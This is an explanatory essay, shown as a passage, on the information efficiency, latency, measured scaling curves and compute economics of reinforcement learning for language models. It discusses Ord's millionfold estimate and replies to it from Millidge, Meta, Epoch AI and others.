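The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that pretraining must raise the success rate before RL can do much. An untrained model asked to complete "The capital of Australia is" would pick the right token about once in 100,000 tries. Pretraining gives the model the answer, while with RL it would learn only that one guess after another was wrong, through most of the vocabulary. RL also becomes less informative when a developer tries to make an already competent model highly reliable, because a success rate of 99% is as uninformative as one of 1%.

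Thinking Machines, an AI company, counts R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts as 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. If RL supplies so little information, a small addition to a model should hold all of it. The company tested this on mathematics problems by freezing a model with 8 billion parameters and training a small add-on. The smallest add-on had about 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as the full model did. That fits Ord's accounting, but it also means a useful skill can be stored in very few parameters.

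Ord accepts that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. Ord also concedes that some bits are more valuable than others, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever is.

### Why a few bits can be enough

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) bases its reply to Ord on the difference in value. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, had agreed with Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with results. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Strong gains sometimes appear in ten steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing.

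According to this July 2026 post, pretraining supplies plenty of information, but because the objective is to predict every token, most of it has little to do with whether a solution works. A mathematician might write "hence" or "therefore", define a variable early or late, and add a remark about an easier case. A model that imitates the text has to learn all of this along with the one substitution that solved the problem. RL supplies only a few bits, but they concern what the developer wants because RL scores only the result.

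Millidge's strongest support comes from comparing imitation and RL on the same text. Developers can collect a model's own successful attempts and train it to imitate them token by token. Millidge reports that this does worse than RL in practice, although it should easily do better if only the amount of information mattered.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, ran a more extreme test at Meta. They froze a model with about 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 added parameters, which take up 26 bytes, on grade-school word problems. RL raised the score from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions raised it to 83%. The RL gain may be smaller than it looks, because another comparison in the paper, using a baseline from earlier work, puts the untrained model at 88%. The average over six mathematics tests is more convincing evidence.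 It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL trained 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when RL trained the whole model.

Twenty-six bytes can't hold much new mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do most of what it needed, and RL made it do so more often. It may even have seen similar problems in pretraining, a suspicion the Meta team mentions about this family of models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few bits can bring out an ability the model almost has, but we can't infer much from it about whether they could build a new one.

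Millidge goes too far in calling the single bit "all signal". Millidge concedes in a footnote that the bit can vary a great deal from one attempt to the next, and the noise that Wei and colleagues measured on longer tasks shows how serious this can be. A pass mark at the end of a million tokens is relevant, but it doesn't show which of those tokens contributed to the pass. Millidge also assumes that the score measures what the developer wants.

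Millidge and Ord agree on the main practical point. Millidge says RL works only on base models that are already strong, because it cannot supply the enormous number of bits needed to learn something like a language from scratch. Both can be right, since Ord is concerned with how many bits RL provides and Millidge with how useful they are. Neither establishes whether RL scales poorly because it provides too little information.

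### Getting more out of each attempt

Partial scores are one way around the shortage. If a program must pass 20 tests, a score that counts the tests passed has 21 possible values and can carry up to 4.4 bits. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few. Partial scores may help most on tasks that the model never completes. If all 16 attempts fail, GRPO can't learn from pass-or-fail scores, but it can learn from the difference between an attempt that passes 12 tests and one that passes 3.

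*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The system trains agents on software projects in which a single attempt lasts hours and uses up to about a million tokens. When an attempt runs out of time, the system scores whatever the agent has built, provided the work can be assessed. Giving all such attempts the same failing score would hide how far each one got.

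A developer can also score individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a separately trained model grades each step of a solution, and a token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores for the steps that follow it. This gives much more feedback, but the feedback is only as good as the grader. Half a proof may also be worth very little if the approach can't be completed, so partial credit can teach a model to do well on the easy half.

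A better starting model helps in a different way, by succeeding more often. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% increases the maximum information in a score from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, and almost every group of 16 attempts is then useful for training. Developers often raise the success rate with "mid-training", an extra round of pretraining on text similar to what they want from RL, such as records of agents using tools. Millidge says mid-training is meant to get the success rate high enough for RL to begin and to reduce how much RL then has to change. Better pretraining can therefore let the same amount of RL compute achieve more.

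### Waiting for the score

Money can buy more compute for a training step, but it has much less effect on how long the step takes. A model writes its tokens in sequence because each depends on those before it. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many attempts at once, but each attempt takes just as long unless the chips or the software get faster. Chen and colleagues measured only about 11 tokens a second per attempt on older chips running hundreds of attempts at once. At that speed, a million tokens would take about a day.

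These delays add up because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps had needed about three hours to generate attempts of a million tokens, generation alone would have taken more than three years.

Developers also have to wait for the slowest attempts, because GRPO cannot compute an advantage until it has every score in a group. *Pacemaker* (2026), a study of how to keep the training hardware busy, describes a group of eight attempts in which seven finished within 148 seconds and the eighth took 470. The slowest groups then held up the rest of the batch. Of 64 groups, 48 were complete after 314 seconds, but the remaining 16 took another 187. In the training runs that *BatchGen* examined, the last few very long attempts accounted for 30–80% of generation time, while most of the GPUs were largely idle.

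Better scheduling recovers some of this time. Wang and colleagues move idle GPUs from generation to training while the slow attempts continue, which made training up to 1.85 times as fast as a standard arrangement. Developers can also train continuously on whatever attempts are ready, even if a slightly older version of the model wrote them. Wei and colleagues allowed their command-line agents to fall up to four versions behind. But Millidge warns that RL on language models is very sensitive to out-of-date attempts and can become unstable, so developers have to limit the gap.

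They can also manage with fewer steps. Wang and colleagues raised the score of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model from 52.5% to 58.5% on a test of building whole software repositories. Each attempt used about 700,000 tokens, but the training took only 48 steps. At three hours a step, that would take six days. Training on attempts that last hours is therefore already practical, at least for improving a model that succeeds about half the time.

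Learning is slower when tasks last weeks. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, said of month-long projects that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." This exaggerates the difficulty for some work, because a project that takes a person a month may take an AI agent a few hours. But the difficulty remains when the delay comes from the outside world. If testing a battery design takes three months of charging and discharging, a model that proposes designs has to wait three months for its score, however fast it reasons.

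Running many long tasks in parallel gives more scores per round but doesn't make the next round start sooner. A developer who waits for week-long tasks to finish gets 52 rounds a year, so 10,400 rounds would take 200 years. A sufficiently accurate simulation can shorten the wait, and so can an early measurement that predicts the final result. Otherwise the developer needs a method that learns more from each round.

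### How much experience people need

People seem to have a method for learning from much less experience. Based on figures in the Transformer overview, Waymo's system has driven about 130,000 times as many real miles as a Florida teenager does in 50 supervised hours.

The ratio is a poor measure of how fast each one learns, though. It leaves out the teenager's earlier experience, which nobody knows how to convert into miles, and it includes the miles that Waymo's cars add after they can already drive. The cars also have to cope without a human driver, while a teenager with a new license still has a lot to learn about ice, fog and other drivers.

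Copying also reduces the practice needed per car, because Waymo can load one trained system into any number of cars, while every new human driver needs another 50 hours. Spread across a fleet of about 130,000 cars, Waymo's 200 million real miles would come to about 1,500 per car, the same as for the teenager.

Pretrained language models make a closer comparison because they too start with a great deal of general knowledge, but they still use far more attempts. A student who tried ten problems a day for ten years would make 36,500 attempts, while R1-Zero made 5.3 million, about 145 times as many. The student also learns more from each attempt, by finding the line where the algebra went wrong or by asking a teacher, while a model trained with the basic form of GRPO gets only the score.

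Millidge thinks prior knowledge explains much of why people learn faster than machines. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play, while a person picks up the same games in minutes because they already know how to see and act and need only a small adjustment. On this account, RL on a strong language model is efficient because the model also starts with relevant knowledge. But this explains only why a learner is quick at something close to what it already knows, and the *ZAYA1-8B* report still calls the sample efficiency of RL an open problem.

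Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and former DeepMind researcher whom Transformer interviewed, doubts that people are better learners in general. They may just be better at learning things that matter in the human world, such as recognizing faces, and those instincts would not help them predict how a protein folds. If so, the gap should vary a lot between skills, and a single ratio for "human sample efficiency" would mean little.

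Needing a lot of practice is also less of a problem in some fields than in others. A model can attempt millions of mathematics problems, because each attempt costs little and a program can check it within moments, but it cannot run millions of clinical trials. Machines therefore most need to learn from a few attempts when each attempt is slow or expensive, and faster chips help least with that kind of work.

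## Measured returns on reinforcement-learning compute

The number of bits learned per attempt and the hours taken per step suggest that RL is inefficient, but they don't show how much a model will gain from ten times as much training. Measuring that requires training for longer and recording the scores. The first large systematic study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, October 2025), reported experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of them at Meta. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

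### A curve with a ceiling

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The team held back 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems, and every 100 training steps it had the model attempt each of them 16 times. The share of correct attempts is the pass rate, R. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

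R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

For example, a model with R₀ = 30%, A = 70% and B = 0.6 has made half of its 40-point gain at C_mid, so it passes 50% of the time. With ten times that compute, it has made 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.6)), or 80%, of the gain and reaches 62%, an increase of 12 points. Another tenfold increase adds about 6 points, bringing it to 68%. All further compute could add only about 2 more.

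The measured curves were much steeper than this, with B between about 1.6 and 2.5 for mathematics. At 1.92, the value for the standard recipe, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain when compute grows about tenfold. With B = 0.6, compute would have to grow about 1,500-fold. In these experiments, little of the gain remained after that tenfold increase, so a developer who wanted more had to change something besides the amount of compute.

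### The ScaleRL recipe

Khatri and colleagues' recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods, starting from something close to GRPO. Some GPUs generate attempts while others train the model, and the generating GPUs switch to the new parameters as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an attempt. If an attempt runs too long, ScaleRL inserts a phrase telling the model that time is up and it must answer. ScaleRL skips any group of attempts that all got the same score, and it permanently drops problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

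ScaleRL also uses a different update rule, called CISPO. GRPO stops learning from a token whose probability has moved too far, while CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps learning from it. ScaleRL also calculates the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. Without this, the programs that generate text and train the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch.

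### Predicting the rest of a run

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 52 days on 80 GPUs. The team estimated a ceiling of 64.5% from the first half of the run, excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and the second half closely followed the predicted curve. The team also trained Scout, a larger Llama model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to correctly predict its progress up to 45,000.

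These tests were easier than they appear from the GPU-hours. By the fitted formula, the smaller model had made 93% of its gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% at 100,000, which left at most about three points to predict. Still, a power law, a reasonable alternative that researchers usually fit to pretraining, failed the same test. Fitted to the same data, it put the ceiling at 100%. When the first 5,000 GPU-hours were left out, its ceiling was 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

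Prediction also requires a stable training recipe. A run with settings modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as too many attempts hit the length limit. Even ScaleRL's ceiling varied slightly across three repeats, so the team treats differences of less than two points as noise.

### Raising the ceiling or climbing faster

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
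| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Scout, the larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer attempts each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it. The formula predicts that at 4,000 GPU-hours the standard run will have made about 70% of its eventual gain and the large-batch run about 15%, so a developer who compared the two on a small compute budget would choose the one with the lower ceiling. Using a bigger model helped most, with Scout passing the smaller model's best performance on a sixth of the RL compute.

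Some changes to the method also raised the ceiling. Adding the higher-precision calculation to the team's starting recipe increased the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and replacing the original update rule with CISPO brought another large improvement. Other choices, such as how to average the losses or normalize the advantages, mostly affected speed.

The distinction is less firm than it sounds. When the team removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, every version ended within about two points of the same ceiling, including the one without the precision fix. Yet the fix helped again on Scout. A component's effect on the ceiling depends on the model and the rest of the recipe. A measured ceiling therefore applies only to one model trained on one set of problems in one way, and another developer may well exceed it.

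A rising pass rate on the held-back problems can also be misleading, because in runs with small batches it kept improving after scores on separate tests had stalled.

### The straight-line alternative

Several papers from 2026 use a simpler formula, the log-linear law:

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. The formula has no ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive it as an approximation to the sigmoid. They used it because most of their runs were too short for the pass rate to level off, and nobody can reliably estimate a ceiling before the curve starts to bend.

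The next table shows why both formulas can fit the same data. It compares the sigmoid from the worked example with its tangent at C_mid, a straight line that rises 13.8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 43.4% | 43.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3.2 | 56.6% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| 100 | 67.6% | 77.6% |
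| 1,000 | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.8% | 105.3% |

Between 0.32 and 3.2 times C_mid, a tenfold range of compute, the two formulas differ by at most about 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. They are ten points apart at 100 times C_mid, and at 10,000 times C_mid the straight-line formula gives a pass rate above 100%. The actual trend must flatten before it reaches 100%, but measurements from the straight part don't show where.

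Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute used. Both laws fitted the early data almost perfectly. After step 200, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened out and mostly followed the sigmoid.

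Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics and for the average across tests, but less reliable for coding and planning. This was a harder test than the one at Meta because it included kinds of task the model had not trained on. Doubling the compute is still a very short extrapolation compared with the millionfold increase in one estimate drawn from OpenAI's charts.

### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

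In both laws the base model is fixed, but a developer also has to decide how much to spend on pretraining it. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, because trying many combinations of pretraining and RL on full-size language models would have cost too much. They pretrained small models on the moves of human games, gave them examples of reasoning written as lists of possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A solution scored 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The main experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

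The results fitted a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute. The first term, f(L), is the pass rate after a fixed amount of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. In the second term, the slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises mainly with the amount of pretraining text and less with model size. Pretraining therefore improves both the score after a given amount of RL and the gain from additional RL.

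Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by their scores after a lot of RL, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between pretraining text and the slope was weaker, at 0.84. If the law holds for large language models, recent improvements in pretraining should also have raised the return on RL.

The team advises using nearly all compute for pretraining when the budget is small and giving RL a larger share as the budget grows. For the smallest model, RL's share of the best allocation rose from 5% to 32%. When the team used the fitted law to search for the best split at many budgets, the share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Pretraining compute should still grow. If a budget rises from 100 to 1,000 units while RL's share goes from 20% to 28%, RL compute grows 14-fold and pretraining compute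 ninefold.

These percentages do not apply directly to language models, because chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and no knowledge of the world, and a program can check every move exactly. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues, but the chess results do not show that DeepSeek should have used more.

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. More pretraining again led to higher scores after RL and faster gains during it. This supports the form of the law, but they did not test how to split a budget with this model. In the chess study, they also measured compute in FLOP rather than money or time. Generating attempts for RL leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle, so a developer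 counting GPU-hours would probably want to give RL a smaller share of the budget than the chess figures suggest.

### How many attempts to make at each problem

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to use an RL budget once a developer has one. They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute by the total number of attempts:

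C = B_p · n · M

B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. A budget of 512,000 attempts allows 1,000 updates with 32 problems per batch and 16 attempts at each problem, or 125 updates with 32 problems per batch and 128 attempts at each problem.

The best number of attempts per problem, n, rose with the budget and then leveled off. Small groups of attempts improved the model quickly at first, but larger groups kept improving it for longer. On problems the main model initially solved 30–60% of the time, 512 attempts worked best at the highest budgets, and using up to 2,048 did not help. On problems it initially solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number was lower, and 512 attempts gave worse final results. The extra attempts went largely to problems the model never solved, which taught it nothing and left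 fewer updates for learning from the other problems.

Larger groups helped partly because an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse at another. By the end of training, the model could barely solve some problems that it could solve at the start. More attempts at each problem made its improvement more even. With 6,000 training problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem, but with only 500 training problems it peaked at 256 attempts, and going higher led the model to overfit, or adapt too closely to the training problems.

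If a larger budget is best used partly for more attempts per update, extra chips can improve a model without lengthening training in proportion, because the attempts can run in parallel. This works least well on hard problems, where the useful number of attempts stops growing sooner.

### A broader test in video games

Researchers have also studied how RL scales outside language models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small game-playing networks at Google DeepMind. They used two games that generate new levels automatically, a space shooter called Starpilot and a game of exploration and survival called Craftax. They fitted scaling laws to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then tested those laws on runs with 10 and 100 times as much compute.

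Average game scores were hard to predict, so the team used Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Two agents play the same levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the better-trained agent to win roughly four comparisons in five. The predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points at 10¹⁸ FLOP and were about 11 percentage points too high in both games at 10¹⁹. In Craftax, the agent trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP rated only 98 Elo points above the best agent trained with a tenth as much, less than half the gain the trend implied. One such result can't show whether returns are diminishing, but it is a reason not to extend the trend much further.

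Progress can also look different depending on the scale. An Elo rating has no maximum, whereas a win rate cannot exceed 100%. If an agent gains d Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, its expected win rate against a fixed opponent is

W(C) = 1 / (1 + (C₀ / C)^(d/400))

where C₀ is the compute at which the two are evenly matched. This is the sigmoid law again, with a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and, for Starpilot, a B of 0.6. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line in Elo and as a flattening curve in win rate. Whether returns are "diminishing" depends in part on which of these a person cares about.

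The largest Craftax run scored 54.0%, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%, although it used 135 billion frames of play instead of 4 billion. A larger network did not always perform better for the same compute. One was ahead of a smaller network at 10¹⁴ FLOP, fell behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and was ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents first learned to fight, then largely gave it up as they learned to reach a more rewarding part of the game. Replacing one skill with another would not require extra capacity, so the smaller network would have benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law applies to every RL task.

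### Microsoft's long climb

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes the largest model with published curves of this kind. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. It had seen no examples of reasoning before RL began. Over thousands of steps, its scores on the 2025 AIME and on hard programming problems rose in what the company describes as a log-linear pattern. The finished model scored 97.0% on the AIME.

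Microsoft was trying to build a good model, not to test a scaling law, and it changed the training setup a great deal along the way. When training collapsed, as it sometimes did, Microsoft trained a base model to imitate about a million solutions from the earlier RL and resumed RL from there. It did the same to switch to newer base models as they became available. It also raised the maximum length of an attempt in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so later steps could use far more compute than early ones.

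In Meta's experiments, longer attempts and better models both raised the ceiling. The steady rise at Microsoft may therefore come from moving to a higher curve each time the old one began to flatten. That would be encouraging for developers, who can do the same, but the chart would then not show what more RL compute would have achieved by itself.

Microsoft also needed a very large supply of tasks. It assembled more than 5 million science and mathematics problems. For software engineering, it started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and ended up with 265,617 tasks that passed its checks. To avoid wasting attempts, it made 16 attempts at most tasks first and went on to the full 128 only if between 5% and 80% succeeded.

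### From small experiments to frontier models

The chess study used up to about 10²⁰ FLOP for RL and the largest video-game runs used 10¹⁹, while the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is 10²⁶. The longest run at Meta used as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, though on newer chips. No one can safely extrapolate a value of A or B across gaps this large, especially when the values changed with batch size and model size within a single study.

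The broader patterns are more likely to carry over. Better pretraining improved the results of RL in both chess and mathematics, and a larger model had a higher performance ceiling in Meta's experiments. Training recipes that performed best with little compute often did worse than others when given more. A frontier developer could use the same methods to forecast its own runs a short way ahead, with far more data than outsiders have.

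The connection to AGI is weaker, because each curve describes success at particular tasks that a program can score. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, each subject had its own curve, with a B of 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. A system meant to do most kinds of paid work might need many such curves, depending on how well skills transfer between subjects. The curves also don't cover work that nobody knows how to score or anything a model learns on the job.

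## The estimate that RL needs a millionfold increase

Few people outside the leading companies can run experiments like Meta's on a frontier model, so outsiders must rely on the occasional chart those companies publish. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate that RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold to bring an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that is right, nobody could afford even one more such improvement from RL alone. The estimate has several steps, and a modest error in any of them changes the result greatly.

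### Two halves of one chart

OpenAI announced o1 with two graphs of its accuracy on the AIME, a high-school mathematics exam, against compute on a logarithmic scale. The first graph shows the compute used for RL, and the second shows the compute the finished model used to answer the questions. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord could tell from the graphs that each axis spanned a factor of almost exactly 100.

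Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase, which Ord rounds to half the gain from inference compute. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL would take four tenfold increases in compute (10,000 times) instead of two (100 times).

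The unrounded percentages give a slightly lower figure. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 3.6 tenfold increases, or 4,300 times the compute. The data can't support much precision, because the AIME has 15 problems and the whole rise in the RL graph amounts to about five more problems solved.

Ord found the same inference slope for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly. Ord also compared Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, its probable starting point, and found it only a little better when their answers were the same length. Most of its advantage came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Ord considers this the main thing RL does for language models, and it means that customers pay for much of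 the gain each time they use the model.

### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

When OpenAI launched o3 in 2025, it showed another graph of AIME scores during RL, this time for both o1 and o3. o1's training spans a thousandfold range of compute, and o3's adds another factor of ten. Over the full 10,000-fold range, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope on the first graph.

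OpenAI's presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that the axis almost certainly counts only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the graph scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

Ord next checks his estimate against answer length. If a tenfold increase in RL compute gives half the improvement of a tenfold increase in inference compute, it should be worth as much as using √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens. OpenAI's charts fit this, since o3 matches o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. But OpenAI may well have improved its training methods and tasks between the two models. If some of the gain came from those improvements, the return on compute alone was even lower than Ord estimates.

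GPT-5 provides less evidence, because OpenAI has not said how much RL compute it used to train the model. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Ord says this would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model, but stresses that the exact amounts are uncertain. The GPT-5 result is therefore consistent with Ord's slope but can't confirm it, because the tenfold figure is itself inferred from the slope.

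### From ten thousand to a million

Ord next compares RL with pretraining, using the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Matching the gain from one of these steps through inference would take roughly 1,000 times more inference compute, a figure Ord takes from two earlier works, one by Andy Jones (2021) and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023).

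A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many for the same gain, so it needs six, which is a factor of 1,000,000. If P, I and R are the increases in pretraining, inference and RL compute that bring equal gains, Ord's figures amount to

R = I² = P³

With P = 100, this gives I = 1,000 and R = 1,000,000.

The exchange rate between pretraining and inference is the weakest part of the argument. Jones studied board games in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, and both works appeared before o1. Ord then combines the rate with a slope measured on a mathematics exam and applies the result to the general improvement between GPT models. Ord calls the estimate an "educated guess", but others who quote the millionfold figure tend to omit that description.

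The figure also applies only if a developer scales up RL and leaves everything else alone, which no developer would do. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online question-and-answer session from February, Ord suggests dividing compute between pretraining, RL and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2. This follows from the formula, because when gains grow with the logarithm of compute, the best share for each use is proportional to its gain per tenfold increase.

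If a developer multiplied all three kinds of compute by 100 and the gains added up, pretraining would contribute one GPT-sized step, inference two thirds of a step and RL one third. By Ord's numbers, RL is still worth paying for, but it would supply only a sixth of the progress.

### Why the early gains were cheap

According to Ord, RL could scale this badly and still have worked so well in 2024 and 2025 because developers started with almost no RL compute. Multiplying a very small amount of compute by ten adds little to the total, as the table shows for a model whose pretraining compute stays fixed at 1 unit.

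| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute makes training about 9% more expensive. By Ord's slope, this gives the same improvement as tripling the length of every answer, which would triple the cost of serving every customer. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and the gain is no larger than before.

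The known figures for early spending fit this account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was "enough to get huge gains". Epoch AI estimated in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that RL for DeepSeek-R1 also cost about $1 million, roughly 20% as much as pretraining. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with similar scores, the figure was below 1%. But that model had first been trained on reasoning written by other models, so less of its improvement had to come from RL.

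Companies could scale up RL cheaply only while it used much less compute than pretraining. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He estimated that the industry had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. He calculates that a run of that size would take five years of the world's electricity.

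The arithmetic here is sound whatever the slope is. A steeper slope would make each tenfold increase more valuable, but an increase after parity would still cost far more than one before it.

### How far the slope can be trusted

The most detailed reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, that Ord was reading slopes from only a few points, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see.

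Ord's November 2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, partly addresses the complaint about the axes. It includes a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. The slope depends only on relative compute, so the missing absolute numbers don't affect it. The other two complaints remain unanswered. The graph also doesn't show how long o1's answers were at each stage of training, so some of the gain credited to RL may have come from the model learning to write longer answers.

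Epoch AI puts more weight on the argument that better methods can change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the ScaleRL recipe produced more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests. OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL compute when it was a small part of the total cost. Developers have probably become more efficient since then, largely by finding better and more varied tasks.

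Doubling the slope in Ord's estimate cuts the required compute by much more than half, because the estimate multiplies exponents. The table below shows how the compute needed to match 100 times more pretraining changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Inference compute needed | RL compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| RL slope of 16.5 points instead of 15 | 1,000 times | 285,000 times |
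| RL slope twice as steep | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| Inference as effective as pretraining | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Doubling the slope would cut the estimate from a millionfold to a thousandfold. That doesn't make a thousandfold the true figure, because the ScaleRL experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the curves have different shapes. A model at Meta made most of its gain within about one tenfold increase in compute and then approached a ceiling, while OpenAI's curve kept rising over four tenfold increases. A steeper curve isn't obviously better if it levels off sooner. The comparison does show that the slope depends on the training recipe, so the slope measured on o1 doesn't describe RL in general.

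Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference often looks like a better use of compute than more RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But RL also lets models do tasks that their predecessors could not do with any amount of inference. Ord's method can only value RL where more inference could have achieved the same result, so it probably undervalues RL on the long, difficult tasks that matter most for AGI. As Ord says, these tasks also tend to need long outputs. Epoch AI disputes only how long that burden will last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

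### Does inefficiency flatten the curve?

Ord wrote that the poor slope fits RL's shortage of information, since RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much to learn from per FLOP as pretraining. A reader of the essay pointed out that this doesn't follow. Suppose a score rises with pretraining compute as

R = a + b · log₁₀(C)

and that RL is simply 10,000 times less efficient. Then

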